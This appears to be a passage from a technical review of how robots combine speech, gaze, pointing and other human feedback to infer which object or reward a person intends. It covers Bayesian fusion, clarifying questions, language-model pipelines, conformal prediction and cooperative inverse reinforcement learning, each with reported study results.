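Suppose the user says "the blue one" but clearly points to the left, where there is only a red cup. If each signal gives 0.90 to its own cup and 0.05 to each of the other two, the product rule leaves the robot split, with 0.49 on the red cup, 0.49 on the blue cup and 0.03 on the remaining one. This uncertainty is sensible because the signals conflict. But if the robot gives speech a weight of 2, it becomes 94 percent sure of the blue cup, and nothing in the final belief shows that the gesture contradicted the speech.

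The rule can also settle on a cup that neither signal favoured. Suppose the words give the three cups likelihoods of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the gesture gives them 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The robot then has a belief of 0.67 in the second, the right-hand red cup. This is reasonable if both signals were slightly off. If one of them was a mistake, such as a misheard word, the robot should have ignored it and followed the other.

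The simulations in LEGS-POMDP show how costly a mistaken signal can be. A simulated robot searched grids of up to 20 by 20 cells for an object, with these success rates:

| Input from the person | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Correct gesture | 62% |
| Correct language | 71% |
| Correct gesture and language | 89% |
| Wrong gesture | 17% |
| Wrong language | 9% |
| Conflicting gesture and language | 2% |

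Adding a correct gesture to correct language improved success by 18 percentage points, which is good evidence that the two complement each other. But a wrong signal was much worse than no signal. On these figures, using language alone is better than ignoring the person only if the language is right more than about 63 percent of the time. For gesture alone, the threshold is about 70 percent.

A robot can guard against mistaken signals by including the possibility of error in its model of the teacher. Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP*, did this in an experiment where 22 people taught a simulated robot to place one ball at a certain distance from another. The teachers could communicate only by pressing the space bar to approve of the robot's actions. The robot's model included a 0.5 percent chance of an accidental press at every half-second step.

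In one trial, the teacher accidentally approved the wrong ball three seconds in. The robot picked it up and tried out tasks that involved it. As time passed without another approval, the robot became more confident that the first had been a mistake, and after 36 seconds it put the ball down and started looking for another. It identified the right task in every trial. The experiment used only one channel, and Woodward and Wood left gaze and pointing to future work, but the same approach would let a robot with several channels treat a signal from one of them as a possible mistake instead of averaging it in. The automatic robot took longer than people who controlled the robot by hand, because it usually waited for a second approval to rule out an accident, whereas they often finished after one.

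### The timing of words and gestures

People make many movements unrelated to their request, such as glancing at the robot, resting a hand on the table, or looking at the next object while still describing the last one. The product rule would count all of these as evidence. Timing can help the robot pick out deliberate gestures, because they tend to come at a particular point in the sentence.

In *Exploring Temporal Dependencies in Multimodal Referring Expressions with Mixed Reality*, Sibirtseva, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2019) tested this with 30 participants, who each asked a robot for 20 Lego blocks. A mixed-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the wearer's view, circled the block to request in orange. Several blocks had the same colour and shape, so words alone were often not enough to identify the right one. A hidden person made the robot's guesses during the study, and the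 researchers later tested their models on the recordings.

They found three common patterns:

- the participant turned their head to the block as they began to speak;
- the participant turned their head to the block and pointed at it while saying a word such as "this";
- the participant turned their head to the block around the time they named its colour, size or shape.

In one recording, the participant's head first turned to an unrelated object, and their left hand did not point at anything useful. When the participant said "this", both their head and left hand pointed at the correct block.

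The basic model was a filter like that of Whitney and colleagues, with head movement added. Sibirtseva and colleagues then multiplied in one more term, for the time gaps between the words and the movements of the head and each hand. The directions of the head and hands remained independent in the model, but the time gaps did not, because the data showed that they were strongly correlated. A further version adjusted the timings to each participant as the session went on. On the first guess, the results were:

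| Model | Correct block | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, head and hands | 55.8% | 25.0 seconds |
| With typical timing | 68.5% | 15.3 seconds |
| With timing adjusted to the person | 76.6% | 13.4 seconds |

The difference in time between the last two rows was not statistically significant, but the other improvements were. No sensors were added, so the whole gain came from a better model of how the existing signals relate to each other. When the models ran out of data before reaching a confident decision, the usual cause was a phrase such as "the same as the previous one", which the keyword-based speech system couldn't interpret. A current language model would probably handle many of these phrases, which might make timing less useful.

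### When to ask a question

A robot can also use its belief to decide whether to ask before it acts. Suppose it gains 10 points for picking up the correct cup, loses 20 for a wrong one and loses 1 for each question, and the user always answers correctly. If the robot's belief that the user wants the right-hand red cup is 0.73, picking it up immediately earns 1.8 points on average. Asking "This one?" first earns an average of 8.7 points, even allowing for another question if the answer is no. When the belief exceeds about 0.97, acting immediately earns more on average than asking.

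Double counting is harmful here because it makes a robot overconfident. The robot that counted ten pictures of the same hand had a belief of 0.98, so it would pick up the cup without asking. The correct figure was 0.73, so the robot would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

A POMDP makes this calculation over a whole sequence of possible actions and answers. *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, by Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, uses one to combine speech and gesture and to decide when the robot should ask a question. According to Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017), the robot hands over the object if it is confident. If not, it holds its gripper over its best guess and asks, "this one?" Digital Trends reported that the system was 25 percent faster and 2.1 percent more accurate than a leading alternative.

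Rosen and colleagues extended the model so that the robot could also choose how to ask. It could look at an item, point at it, or highlight it with a coloured sphere in the user's headset. Pointing takes longer than looking but is easier to interpret, so the robot looks at items that are far apart and points at items that are close together. Highlighting is quick and clear.

In one study, 80 participants asked for one of six items: three identical red markers, two identical glasses and a rubber duck. Some markers were only 10 centimetres apart. The robot picked the right item 72 percent of the time when it couldn't ask questions, 82 percent when it could ask by looking or pointing, and 93 percent when it could ask through the headset. The average times were 7.6, 8.1 and 5.1 seconds respectively. The robot received speech, gaze and pointing from the person in all three conditions, so the study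 measures the benefit of asking, and of asking clearly, but not of combining the person's signals.

Zou, Chandan and colleagues (2023), in *ARDIE*, instead have the robot choose which channel the person should use next. The user wants a robot arm to stack blocks, and the robot has to work out which block comes next. At each step, a POMDP chooses one of three actions:

- ask the user to look at the block, which gives its position;
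- ask the user a spoken question, which gives a property such as its colour;
- project an image of the block, in the place where it would go, into the user's headset.

Looking carries a smaller penalty than speaking. Projecting the right block earns a large reward and projecting the wrong one incurs a large penalty, so the robot gathers information until it is confident enough to project an image. The user then confirms the image before the arm moves, or rejects it and chooses again. In the demonstration, the robot first asked the user to look, then asked for the colour, and finally projected an image of a large green block in place.

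Zou and colleagues assume that each answer is correct with probability 0.8. If only two blocks are possible, the robot's belief in the indicated block is 0.80 after one answer, 0.94 after two matching answers and 0.98 after three. These figures again assume that errors are independent. If the headset is badly calibrated, a second look will repeat the error of the first, whereas a spoken question is more likely to expose it. Zou and colleagues didn't run a user study, so it isn't known how accurate the answers are or whether people like working this way.

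### Choosing a type of feedback to learn a reward

All the experiments so far concern which object a person means, except the space-bar experiment, where the goal was an end state. Research on combining signals to learn rewards uses the same mathematics but mostly different signals, such as demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and the off switch. It also relies mostly on simulation.

Jeon and colleagues give a small example with a robot arm that has to trade off efficiency against distance from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 possible sets of weights. A designer first chose weights that worked well in two scenes, but many other sets produced the same behaviour there and very different behaviour in two new scenes. Next, a human improved one of the robot's paths, which ruled out weights that gave up too much efficiency to stay away from the table. A comparison between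 two paths then removed the remaining bad options, so every set of weights left produced the right behaviour in all four scenes. The robot learned a trade-off, but this is one constructed case with feedback that was always correct.

To decide which type of feedback to request, the robot can calculate the expected information gain of each. It works out how much each possible answer would change its belief, then averages the changes, weighted by each answer's probability. With the three cups and the belief of 0.73, asking "Is it red?" would yield 0.55 bits of information on average, because the robot already expects a yes. Asking "Is it this one?" about the right-hand red cup would yield 0.85 bits, so it is the better question. The robot can use the same calculation to choose between requesting a demonstration and requesting a comparison, and it can subtract a penalty for the person's time.

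Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in simulated grid worlds with three reward features. They used a simpler measure, the number of candidate reward functions each type of feedback would eliminate. Demonstrations eliminated many at first but soon stopped helping, while comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed the set further. A robot that could choose between the two types chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. It ended up with lower regret than a robot that used only demonstrations, and reached that level in fewer steps than one that used only comparisons.

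Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, explain why this happens. A demonstration shows that one path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point, which gives the robot many constraints at once. But it doesn't show which of two imperfect paths is better, whereas a comparison can rank any two paths. In their test environment, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards after five pieces of feedback, but comparisons left the smallest range when feedback was unlimited. Larian and colleagues prove that the result for unlimited feedback holds in general under mild conditions.

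Both results assume that the person demonstrates perfectly. A user who can't attend to everything at once while demonstrating might do better with comparisons from the start.

### Choosing where to teach

Larian and colleagues also prove that some ambiguities can't be resolved by more feedback of any type. Suppose every route across the user's kitchen passes the laptop at the same distance. No number of demonstrations, comparisons or corrections there would show the robot how much the user values clearance. It needs feedback from a different room, where some routes pass closer to the laptop than others.

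Their method therefore chooses environments before feedback. It lists every constraint on the reward that any piece of feedback could provide in any of the training environments. It then repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most constraints not yet covered, and finally chooses pieces of feedback in the same way. The teacher is a program that is given the true reward and designed to convey it efficiently.

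They tested the method in two sets of 50 simulated environments, holding back 10 from each set for testing. In one set, an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, and the reward weighted distance to the goal, touching lava, being next to lava, and each step taken. The method reached zero or nearly zero regret in the new environments, while feedback chosen at random left clear errors. It needed an average of 4.9 environments for demonstrations and 8.9 for the off switch, while random choice needed 6.2 and 11.0.

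When the feedback was random, the off switch worked better than comparisons in the lava environments, contrary to the general ranking. Lava was the most important thing to learn about in these environments. The simulated teacher pressed the switch just before the agent touched lava, while two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. The timing of a signal can therefore matter as much as its type.

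The experiments also combined demonstrations with each of the other feedback types, and regret was again close to zero. The method had already reached about the same result with each type alone, so this doesn't show that mixing types is better. The clear gain came from choosing good environments. No human teachers took part and the feedback contained no errors, so the experiments didn't test the main reason to want a second channel, which is to compensate for errors.

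### What the choice of channel reveals

Independence between signals can also fail in reward learning because the user chooses which signal to give. If the user can either push the arm or switch it off, switching it off is also a decision not to push. Jeon and colleagues call this decision the meta-choice and treat it as another source of information about the reward.

One model treats giving feedback as a choice in two stages. The user first picks a type of feedback, favouring types that would lead to better robot behaviour, and then picks a particular signal of that type. The Boltzmann formula applies at both stages, with a separate coefficient, β₀, for how well the user picks the type.

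Suppose a push would bend the arm's path away from the laptop but still take the cup fairly close to it. A user who mainly wants the cup delivered scores the pushed path 2 and stopping 0. A user who wants the cup nowhere near the laptop scores the pushed path 0 and stopping 1. With β₀ set to 1, the first user switches the arm off 12 percent of the time and the second 73 percent. If the robot starts at even odds and the user hits the switch instead of pushing, the probability it assigns to the second kind of user rises to 0.86.

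Jeon and colleagues simulated a similar situation, in which an agent had to reach a goal near lava. When every available correction led through lava, the simulated person tended to switch the agent off. An agent that took this meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad. When the person had a good correction and used it, the agent inferred from the unused off switch that reaching the goal was important. In both cases, it learned more and had lower regret than an agent that considered only the signal.

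The inference depends on the assumption that people choose channels for this reason. A user with both hands full will speak instead of pushing, whatever they think about the laptop, and a user who has never noticed the off switch will never press it. Jeon and colleagues simulated people who picked a type of feedback at random, and found that an agent that treated the choice as evidence had much higher regret. They recommend dropping the assumption for people who seem to choose badly. A household robot would have to learn how each user chooses, and would need to see the same person use several channels before it could tell a preference about the laptop from a habit of talking.

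## Leaving the combination to a trained model

To multiply likelihoods, a robot needs a list of possible goals and a rule for how well each signal fits each goal, and a designer has to write both. That is manageable for three cups on a table, but a user at home might say "Put my coffee somewhere the cat can't get it", and the designer is unlikely to have listed that goal.

The alternative is to give the signals to a model already trained on large amounts of text and images. A large language model takes text, such as a transcript of the request and a list of the objects near the user's finger. A vision-language model also takes images. Either can return an interpretation of the request, a plan, or a reward function. A vision-language-action model outputs the robot's movements.

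Such models handle words that nobody listed in advance, as well as vague or garbled input that a keyword system could not match. They also contain common knowledge, for example that cats jump onto shelves and that full cups spill.

But the designer can no longer see how the robot reached its conclusion. When multiplication gave the right-hand red cup a belief of 0.73, anyone could trace that number back to a likelihood of 0.45 for the words and 0.50 for the gesture. A model that answers "the red cup on the right" gives no such breakdown. The model also has no fixed rule for conflicting signals, so it might follow the words on one occasion and the gesture on the next.

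### From a vague request to a set of drives

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use language models to produce something very close to a reward function. Their robot learns its own skills, and drives steer the learning. A drive is a formula that measures how urgently the robot needs to do something, and it falls to zero when the job is done. The framework turns a request into drives in three stages, each with its own language model:

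1. The alignment stage rewrites the request as a precise paragraph. It can ask the user questions, and the user decides when the paragraph is right. If the user supplies a picture, GPT-4o first describes it in words.
2. The mission stage splits the paragraph into end states, such as "red apple in hand", and gives each a weight for its importance.
3. The drive stage writes a formula in Python for each mission.

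When the request was to arrange apples by colour, the drive for moving the red apple to the right side of the table was max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's position and 0.5 is the middle. The drive is 0.3 when the apple is at 0.2 and falls to zero when the apple reaches the middle. A designer can check this formula without knowing how the model produced it.

The tests used three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders by size. For each one, Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues wrote 15 vague requests, such as "Place the apples where they belong", and prepared three images of the intended result. They ran the 45 requests with and without an image, and with and without dialogue. They compared each paragraph from the alignment stage with an ideal description they had written by hand.

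The comparison used cosine similarity. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

Without dialogue, images raised the scores significantly for the apples and the sorting but not for the stacking. With dialogue, scores were high for all three purposes. Adding an image then made little difference to the scores, but it shortened the conversation from an average of 4.5 rounds to 3. Some conversations without an image took as many as 11 rounds.

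The ideal description for the sorting task has the red cylinder in the green basket and the blue cylinder in the yellow one. The user had to be involved because a model would not arrive at that arrangement from the instruction "Sort the cylinders on the table" or from common knowledge.

However, cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether the robot understood. "Put the red apple on the right and the green apple on the left" would probably score as very similar to the same sentence with the colours swapped, although the robot would do the opposite. The ideal descriptions are also step-by-step paragraphs that refer to items as "object2" or "object3", so a model could raise its score just by copying that style.

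The later stages provide a better test, because an expert checked whether the missions and drives would work. Dialogue significantly increased the share of valid missions. But for stacking, 6 of 15 drives were invalid, even though the descriptions behind them had scored well on similarity. The drive stage did much better when it started from the ideal description, so Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues blame ambiguities that remained in the descriptions after the dialogue and that the similarity scores had not revealed.

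In a final experiment, a robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, it typically needed three or four steps, which is close to the minimum.

The mission weights mostly encode the order of the steps, though they look like a record of the user's values. In the apple example, the weights are 0.2 for picking up the red apple, 0.4 for placing it, 0.6 for picking up the green apple and 0.8 for placing it. They rise because the prompt specifies higher weights for later missions, and nothing suggests that the user cares twice as much about where the green apple ends up as about where the red one does.

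### Adding gaze and pointing

In that framework the user can speak and show pictures but can't point. *IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model speech, gaze and pointing together, and is designed to allow for imprecision in all three. The user wears a headset that tracks eyes and fingers, and presses a button on a ring to mark when a look or gesture counts. The system lists every object within 14 degrees of the gaze and 11 degrees of a pointing finger. GPT-4o receives this list, the transcript and a map of the objects in the house. It returns nine possible instructions, most likely first, and the user selects the right one.

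The prompt also includes a rule that when signals conflict, speech has priority, and gaze and pointing count equally. Designers can calculate the exact effect of giving speech a weight of 2 in the product rule, but they have to test the model to find out how strongly it favours speech.

In the first study, 12 people asked a virtual robot to fetch or move things in a simulated home with 7 rooms and 95 objects. The correct instruction was among the nine guesses in 73.6 percent of trials, and in 95.4 percent after the researchers corrected a problem with the output format and transcription errors caused by accents. Misinterpretation by the language model accounted for 5.4 percent of the original errors, or about 1.4 percent of all trials. That rate is very low, but the standard was lenient because only one of the nine guesses had to be correct.

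The system was significantly more accurate with full spoken commands than with vague commands accompanied by gaze or pointing. The vague commands were shorter but took just as long, partly because half of the participants, by their own account, looked or pointed after they finished speaking.

In a second study, 12 new participants used the complete system in their own language. When they could combine the channels however they liked, they were about as fast and accurate as with speech alone, but reported significantly less mental demand. After brief training in saying as little as possible, such as "Bring" while pointing, their first attempts were less accurate than when they combined the channels freely. Liu and colleagues report that the model needed about 15 seconds to generate its guesses. The main advantage of the extra channels was therefore convenience, especially for users in the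 middle of a conversation with someone else.

### Giving each channel a separate job

A designer can avoid most conflicts between channels by using each one for different information. *MRPoS* (Iglesius, Kobayashi and Uranishi, 2026) does this for a mobile robot, taking only the position from pointing and only the orientation from speech. The user points at a spot on the floor through a mixed-reality headset and says which object the robot should face when it gets there, for example "Make an object here facing the tissue box", where "object" means a virtual marker for the destination.

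The language model only picks out the names of known objects from the transcript, but it makes the system more tolerant of transcription errors. For example, the model recognised the tissue box when the transcript read "Tish box". The system then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the angle from the spot to the object.

Sixteen participants compared this system with an earlier one in which they placed and turned each marker using hand gestures:

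| | Hand gestures only | Pointing and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one destination | 17.2 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time for three destinations | 42.9 seconds | 17.9 seconds |
| Workload score | 35.3 | 21.7 |
| Rotation error, one destination | 4.7° | 8.3° |
| Rotation error, three destinations | 3.0° | 3.8° |

The differences in time and workload were statistically significant, as was the larger rotation error for three destinations, though 3.8 degrees would rarely matter when a robot only has to face a television. The study shows that speech can usefully replace some gestures, but it doesn't show how much pointing adds to speech, because it had no condition with speech alone.

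The fixed rules also make some failures easy to predict. The system samples the pointer's position ten times a second, groups samples that lie close together, and takes the largest group as the destination, so a user who hesitates over the wrong spot for long enough will send the robot there. A designer can see this by reading the rule, but would have to test a large model to learn how it behaves.

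*MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) lets the user push an industrial robot arm to fine-tune its path, say something like "avoid the blue box" to make a larger change, or drag points along the path on a screen. Whichever channel the user chooses, most changes add a point that the path must pass through, so the user can make a rough change by voice and then refine it by hand.

The language model in this system chooses from eight functions that the developers have checked in advance, and it can't write its own code for the robot. The software rejects any value outside fixed limits, such as a contact force above 30 newtons. In separate tests, the model interpreted between 80 and 100 percent of commands as intended, depending on the type of change. Its most common mistake was adding an unrequested change of speed. The screen shows the original path in blue and the new one in yellow,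 so the user can notice errors before the arm moves.

When Knauer and colleagues demonstrated the system at a trade fair in 2025, they observed that visitors tended to push the arm for small adjustments, speak for general changes and use the screen for checking. They give no counts and leave a formal user study to future work. These observations are some evidence of which channel people prefer for each job, but they don't show whether three channels produce better results than one.

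### Instructions and values

IntenBot, MRPoS and MOMO all follow instructions, which is a different task from learning what a person values. If a user tells the arm in MOMO to avoid a laptop, the language model calls a function that bends the path around the laptop at a chosen distance. The robot still has no estimate of how much delay the user would accept for the extra clearance, so it has no basis for deciding what to do if the detour gets longer.

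A robot that learns rewards would treat the same sentence as evidence about the user's weights, and could apply what it learned to other paths and tasks. Language models can also help with this, as in Masked IRL, where one picks out the relevant features.

A model trained by reinforcement learning still has this problem, because someone has to choose the reward. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot assistant to help people find objects at home, using speech, pointing and actions such as opening a drawer. They gave it 2 points for finding the object and deducted 1 for each action, 2 for failing within 20 turns, and 50 for taking steps in an impossible order. The robot therefore learns to finish quickly with everyone, including a user who would rather take longer and do more of the searching.

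The trained part is the interaction manager, which decides what the robot should say and do next. It tracks the type of object, its possible location and the object itself, each of which is either unknown, a match with what the user has in mind, or a mismatch. The manager was trained with a simulated user built from recordings of older people and nursing students searching for things together. The training also turned a quarter of the matches into mismatches so that the manager would learn to recover from misunderstandings.

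Twelve healthy adults then worked with the real robot in 75 trials. They found the object in 96 percent of the trials, taking an average of 6.3 turns. Of the robot's 469 responses, 46 were unsuitable, and the manager itself caused only 15.2 percent of these. The rest mostly came from errors in perception. The robot misidentified 13.6 percent of pointing gestures and the purpose of 15.1 percent of utterances.

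A previous version with a hand-written manager had a success rate of 85.7 percent. The improvement since then may not be due to learning, because the rates of serious speech errors and pointing errors also fell by more than half between the two studies. The manager's accuracy rose only from 96.9 to 97.8 percent, and the earlier study had only seven participants. The learned manager seems to be about as good as the hand-written one, which is still useful because nobody had to write its rules.

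### How well current models read a pointing finger

IntenBot, MRPoS and the object-finding assistant all accept pointing and use separate software to interpret it. Giving the camera image directly to a vision-language model would be simpler, but tests from 2026 suggest that these models are surprisingly bad at identifying where a finger points.

*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on first-person images of a hand pointing at something, with questions such as "How do I use this?" Some images came from simulated rooms and others from volunteers wearing smart glasses. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62 percent, GPT-5.2 Instant 59 percent and people 96 percent. Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score about 30 percent.

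The models most often erred by choosing an object right next to the finger or by ignoring the gesture and choosing something eye-catching. In one example, the user points at a white jacket, but perspective makes the finger appear closer to a brown one, and the models choose the brown one. In the simulated scenes, Gemini 3 Pro did worse when the question mentioned pointing (51 percent) than when it used only the word "this" (60 percent). A model that followed the finger should have done at least as well when the question mentioned pointing.

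*Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) suggests that models struggle with pointing because their training data rarely pairs gestures with phrases such as "this one", and because most have no mechanism for interpreting the position of a hand. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on simulated pointing, its score on real images rose from 58 to 72 percent. The commercial models in the test date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

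Robots face the same difficulty. *GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot running the vision-language-action model π0.5 moved toward the peach, mango or carrot that a person pointed at. The researchers then used separate software to find the joints of the hand, and drew the hand's skeleton and a line extending from the index finger onto the camera image. They also gave a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, images with and without the drawing. *Instance-anchored interaction evidence* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a model plan what a robot should do next from videos in which a person points at or handles objects, some of them identical. Software tracked each object through the video, measured how the hands and forearms lined up with it, and gave the model the result as text.

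| Model and task | Images or video alone | With the gesture analysed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: name the object | 40% | 90% |
| π0.5: move toward the object | 47% | 70% |
| Vision-language model with 32 billion parameters: plan the task | 27.5% | 57.4% |

Gemini's 40 percent is barely better than guessing among three objects. It correctly described the gesture in 75 percent of trials, so it could usually tell that the person was pointing, but not at what. Adding written descriptions of the gesture and the task raised π0.5 to 87 percent. The improvements are large, although the samples are small, with 20 trials for Gemini and 30 for π0.5.

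Xiao and colleagues did better still, at 64.2 percent, when they replaced the language model with a program that follows fixed rules. Under its rules for pointing, a person indicates one or more objects and then a destination. But pointing was still the hardest case, and the program placed every object correctly, without disturbing any others, in only 16.9 percent of the pointing tasks.

Robot models work well when the user indicates an object precisely. In *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026), users click on an object in the robot's camera image, and software outlines it for the model. With types of object absent from training, the robot succeeded in 100 percent of trials with clicks and 16.7 percent with language alone. Unlike a pointing finger, a click leaves almost no doubt about which object the user means. For now, a robot that needs to understand pointing should probably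 calculate the direction explicitly and let the model interpret the result.

### Getting a usable probability from a model

A robot that relies on a model also needs a way to detect when it should ask a question. One rough signal is that repeated runs of the model give different results. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that a clear purpose produced essentially the same drives every time, while an ambiguous one often produced different sets. They suggest restarting the dialogue when the drives vary. But this signal will miss consistent mistakes, such as always choosing the object nearest the finger even when the person means a different one.

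Conformal prediction is a more rigorous statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options with a known chance of including the right one. The designer first collects requests whose right answers are known and records the score the model gave each of those answers. With 99 such requests and a target of 90 percent, the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold. For each new request, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold.

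Suppose a model gives the three cups scores of 0.15, 0.73 and 0.13. How far the robot should trust these scores depends on the model's record. If the threshold is 0.30, only the cup with 0.73 remains, and the robot can pick it up. If the model has often been confident and wrong, the threshold might be 0.12, so all three cups remain and the robot should ask.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the method to a vision-language model that chooses among possible robot actions, with "none" as an option in case all of them are wrong. *CPNav* (2026) applies it to a model that scores movements for a robot searching an unfamiliar building. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) describes an image search system that accepts a small set and responds to a large one by asking the question with the highest expected information gain.

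The guarantee holds only on average, and only for requests similar to those in the original collection. A robot calibrated with people who point carefully could fail much more often with someone in a hurry. An average of 90 percent could combine 99 percent for clear spoken requests with 60 percent for vague gestures. The image-search system handles this unevenness by setting a separate threshold for each type of query, and a household robot could do the same for requests that depend on pointing.

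Conformal prediction also requires past cases with known answers. These are easy to collect for cups, since the user can confirm which one they meant, but much harder for trade-offs, because few users know how much weight they give each side.

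## People who teach on purpose and robots that expect it

A user who wants the arm to be careful around laptops may guide it along a much wider detour than they would take themselves, exaggerating the movement as people do when they teach a child. The formula for demonstrations assumes that people choose a path only for how well it serves their goals. A robot that applies it to this detour will conclude that the user would accept a very long delay for a little more clearance. To interpret the detour correctly, the robot has to consider that the user may have been teaching.

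### A game in which only the human knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the weights θ that determine it. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible weights. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did.

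The shared reward fixes an oddity of inverse reinforcement learning. People's morning behaviour often shows that they want coffee, and a robot that simply adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. In the game, the robot's aim is for the person to get coffee. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, because both receive more reward when the robot is better informed.

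Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that the best teacher doesn't always behave like an expert. A person values a paperclip at 0.49 points and a staple at 0.51. The person can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Someone working alone would make two staples, for 1.02 points. A robot that expects people to work this way would estimate the value of a paperclip at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 points, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points.

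When both players use their best strategies, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. Although the example is tiny, the robot learns a trade-off from it.

The best pair of strategies for any such game can be found by solving a POMDP, but this assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies before the game starts. A designer can program the robot to follow its strategy but can't ensure that the user will follow theirs.

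### Solving for both players together

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace this perfectly coordinated partner with a model of how people make choices. Their solution has four parts:

1. The human chooses an action a with probability proportional to exp(β × Q(a, b, θ)). Here Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action, b is the robot's current belief and θ is the true goal. (The full version also includes the state of the world and the robot's latest action.)
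2. The robot sees the action and multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability that this formula gives.
3. The robot then takes the action with the highest expected Q under its new belief.
4. Q depends on what the robot will do later, which depends on how it interprets the human, which in turn depends on Q. The method therefore works backwards from the end of the task and, at each step, finds a choice rule and an interpretation that fit each other.

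The new ingredient is b. In the earlier formula for demonstrations, the score of a path didn't depend on what the robot believed. Here, an action that corrects a mistaken belief scores higher because it leads to better help later. The human is pedagogic because they take this into account, and the robot is pragmatic because it assumes that they do. (Pragmatic listeners interpret sentences in a similar way.)

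Fisac and colleagues illustrate the solution with a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Both the human and the robot can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The human wants soup, but the robot at first believes that the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human waits.

A pragmatic robot infers from the human's waiting that they probably want soup, because a person who wanted salad would probably have added the spinach. A literal robot, which uses standard inference, assumes that the human acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. Such a person could leave the spinach to the robot, so the robot learns little from the wait. The human acts the same way in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot makes soup.

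For example, a robot might start with a probability of 0.8 that a person wants salad and 0.2 that they want soup. If people who want soup would wait 80 percent of the time and people who want salad only 10 percent, seeing the person wait raises the probability of soup to 0.67. If both groups would wait equally often, it stays at 0.2.

With four possible recipes and equal starting odds, the team's success rates were:

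| How reliably the human chooses | Standard inference | Pragmatic-pedagogic solution |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

A random guess among four recipes is right 25 percent of the time, so neither method does much better than chance at β = 1. The pragmatic-pedagogic solution outperforms the other only when the human chooses fairly reliably.

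These results come from a simulation with no human participants. A program chose the human's actions using the same formula that the pragmatic robot used to interpret them, so the robot's model of its partner was always correct. The simulated human also differed between conditions, taking the robot's belief into account in one and ignoring it in the other, so the pragmatic robot alone doesn't explain the difference between 46 and 97 percent.

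*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) varied the teacher and the learner separately, again using artificial agents for both. Its score combines how often the learner inferred the goal with how often it reached that goal. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary teacher and a literal learner scored 0.15. Making only the learner pragmatic raised the score to 0.52, and making the teacher pedagogic as well raised it to 0.62.

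Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve these games exactly. This let them solve larger problems, in which teaching behaviour also emerged. But faster computation doesn't make the model of the human more accurate. For the result to carry over to a real kitchen, users must want to inform the robot, know roughly what it believes, and share its conventions about what signals mean.

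### Whether people try to inform the robot

People change their behaviour when asked to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) reports two experiments with 60 participants each. In one, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Half only had to reach the goal, and the other half had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, some routes made the destination clearer than others. Participants who were showing took a clearer route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal.

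In the other experiment, each of three tile colours was either harmless or lost people points. People who were showing went out of their way to step on harmless coloured tiles, and sometimes walked back and forth over them. They revisited places 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from their paths than from the others', although it wasn't designed to account for teaching.

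This is good evidence that people can teach by demonstration without training. But the instructions described the learner as another person, and participants earned a bonus if that person did well. Someone unloading a dishwasher beside a robot may not be thinking about what the robot is learning.

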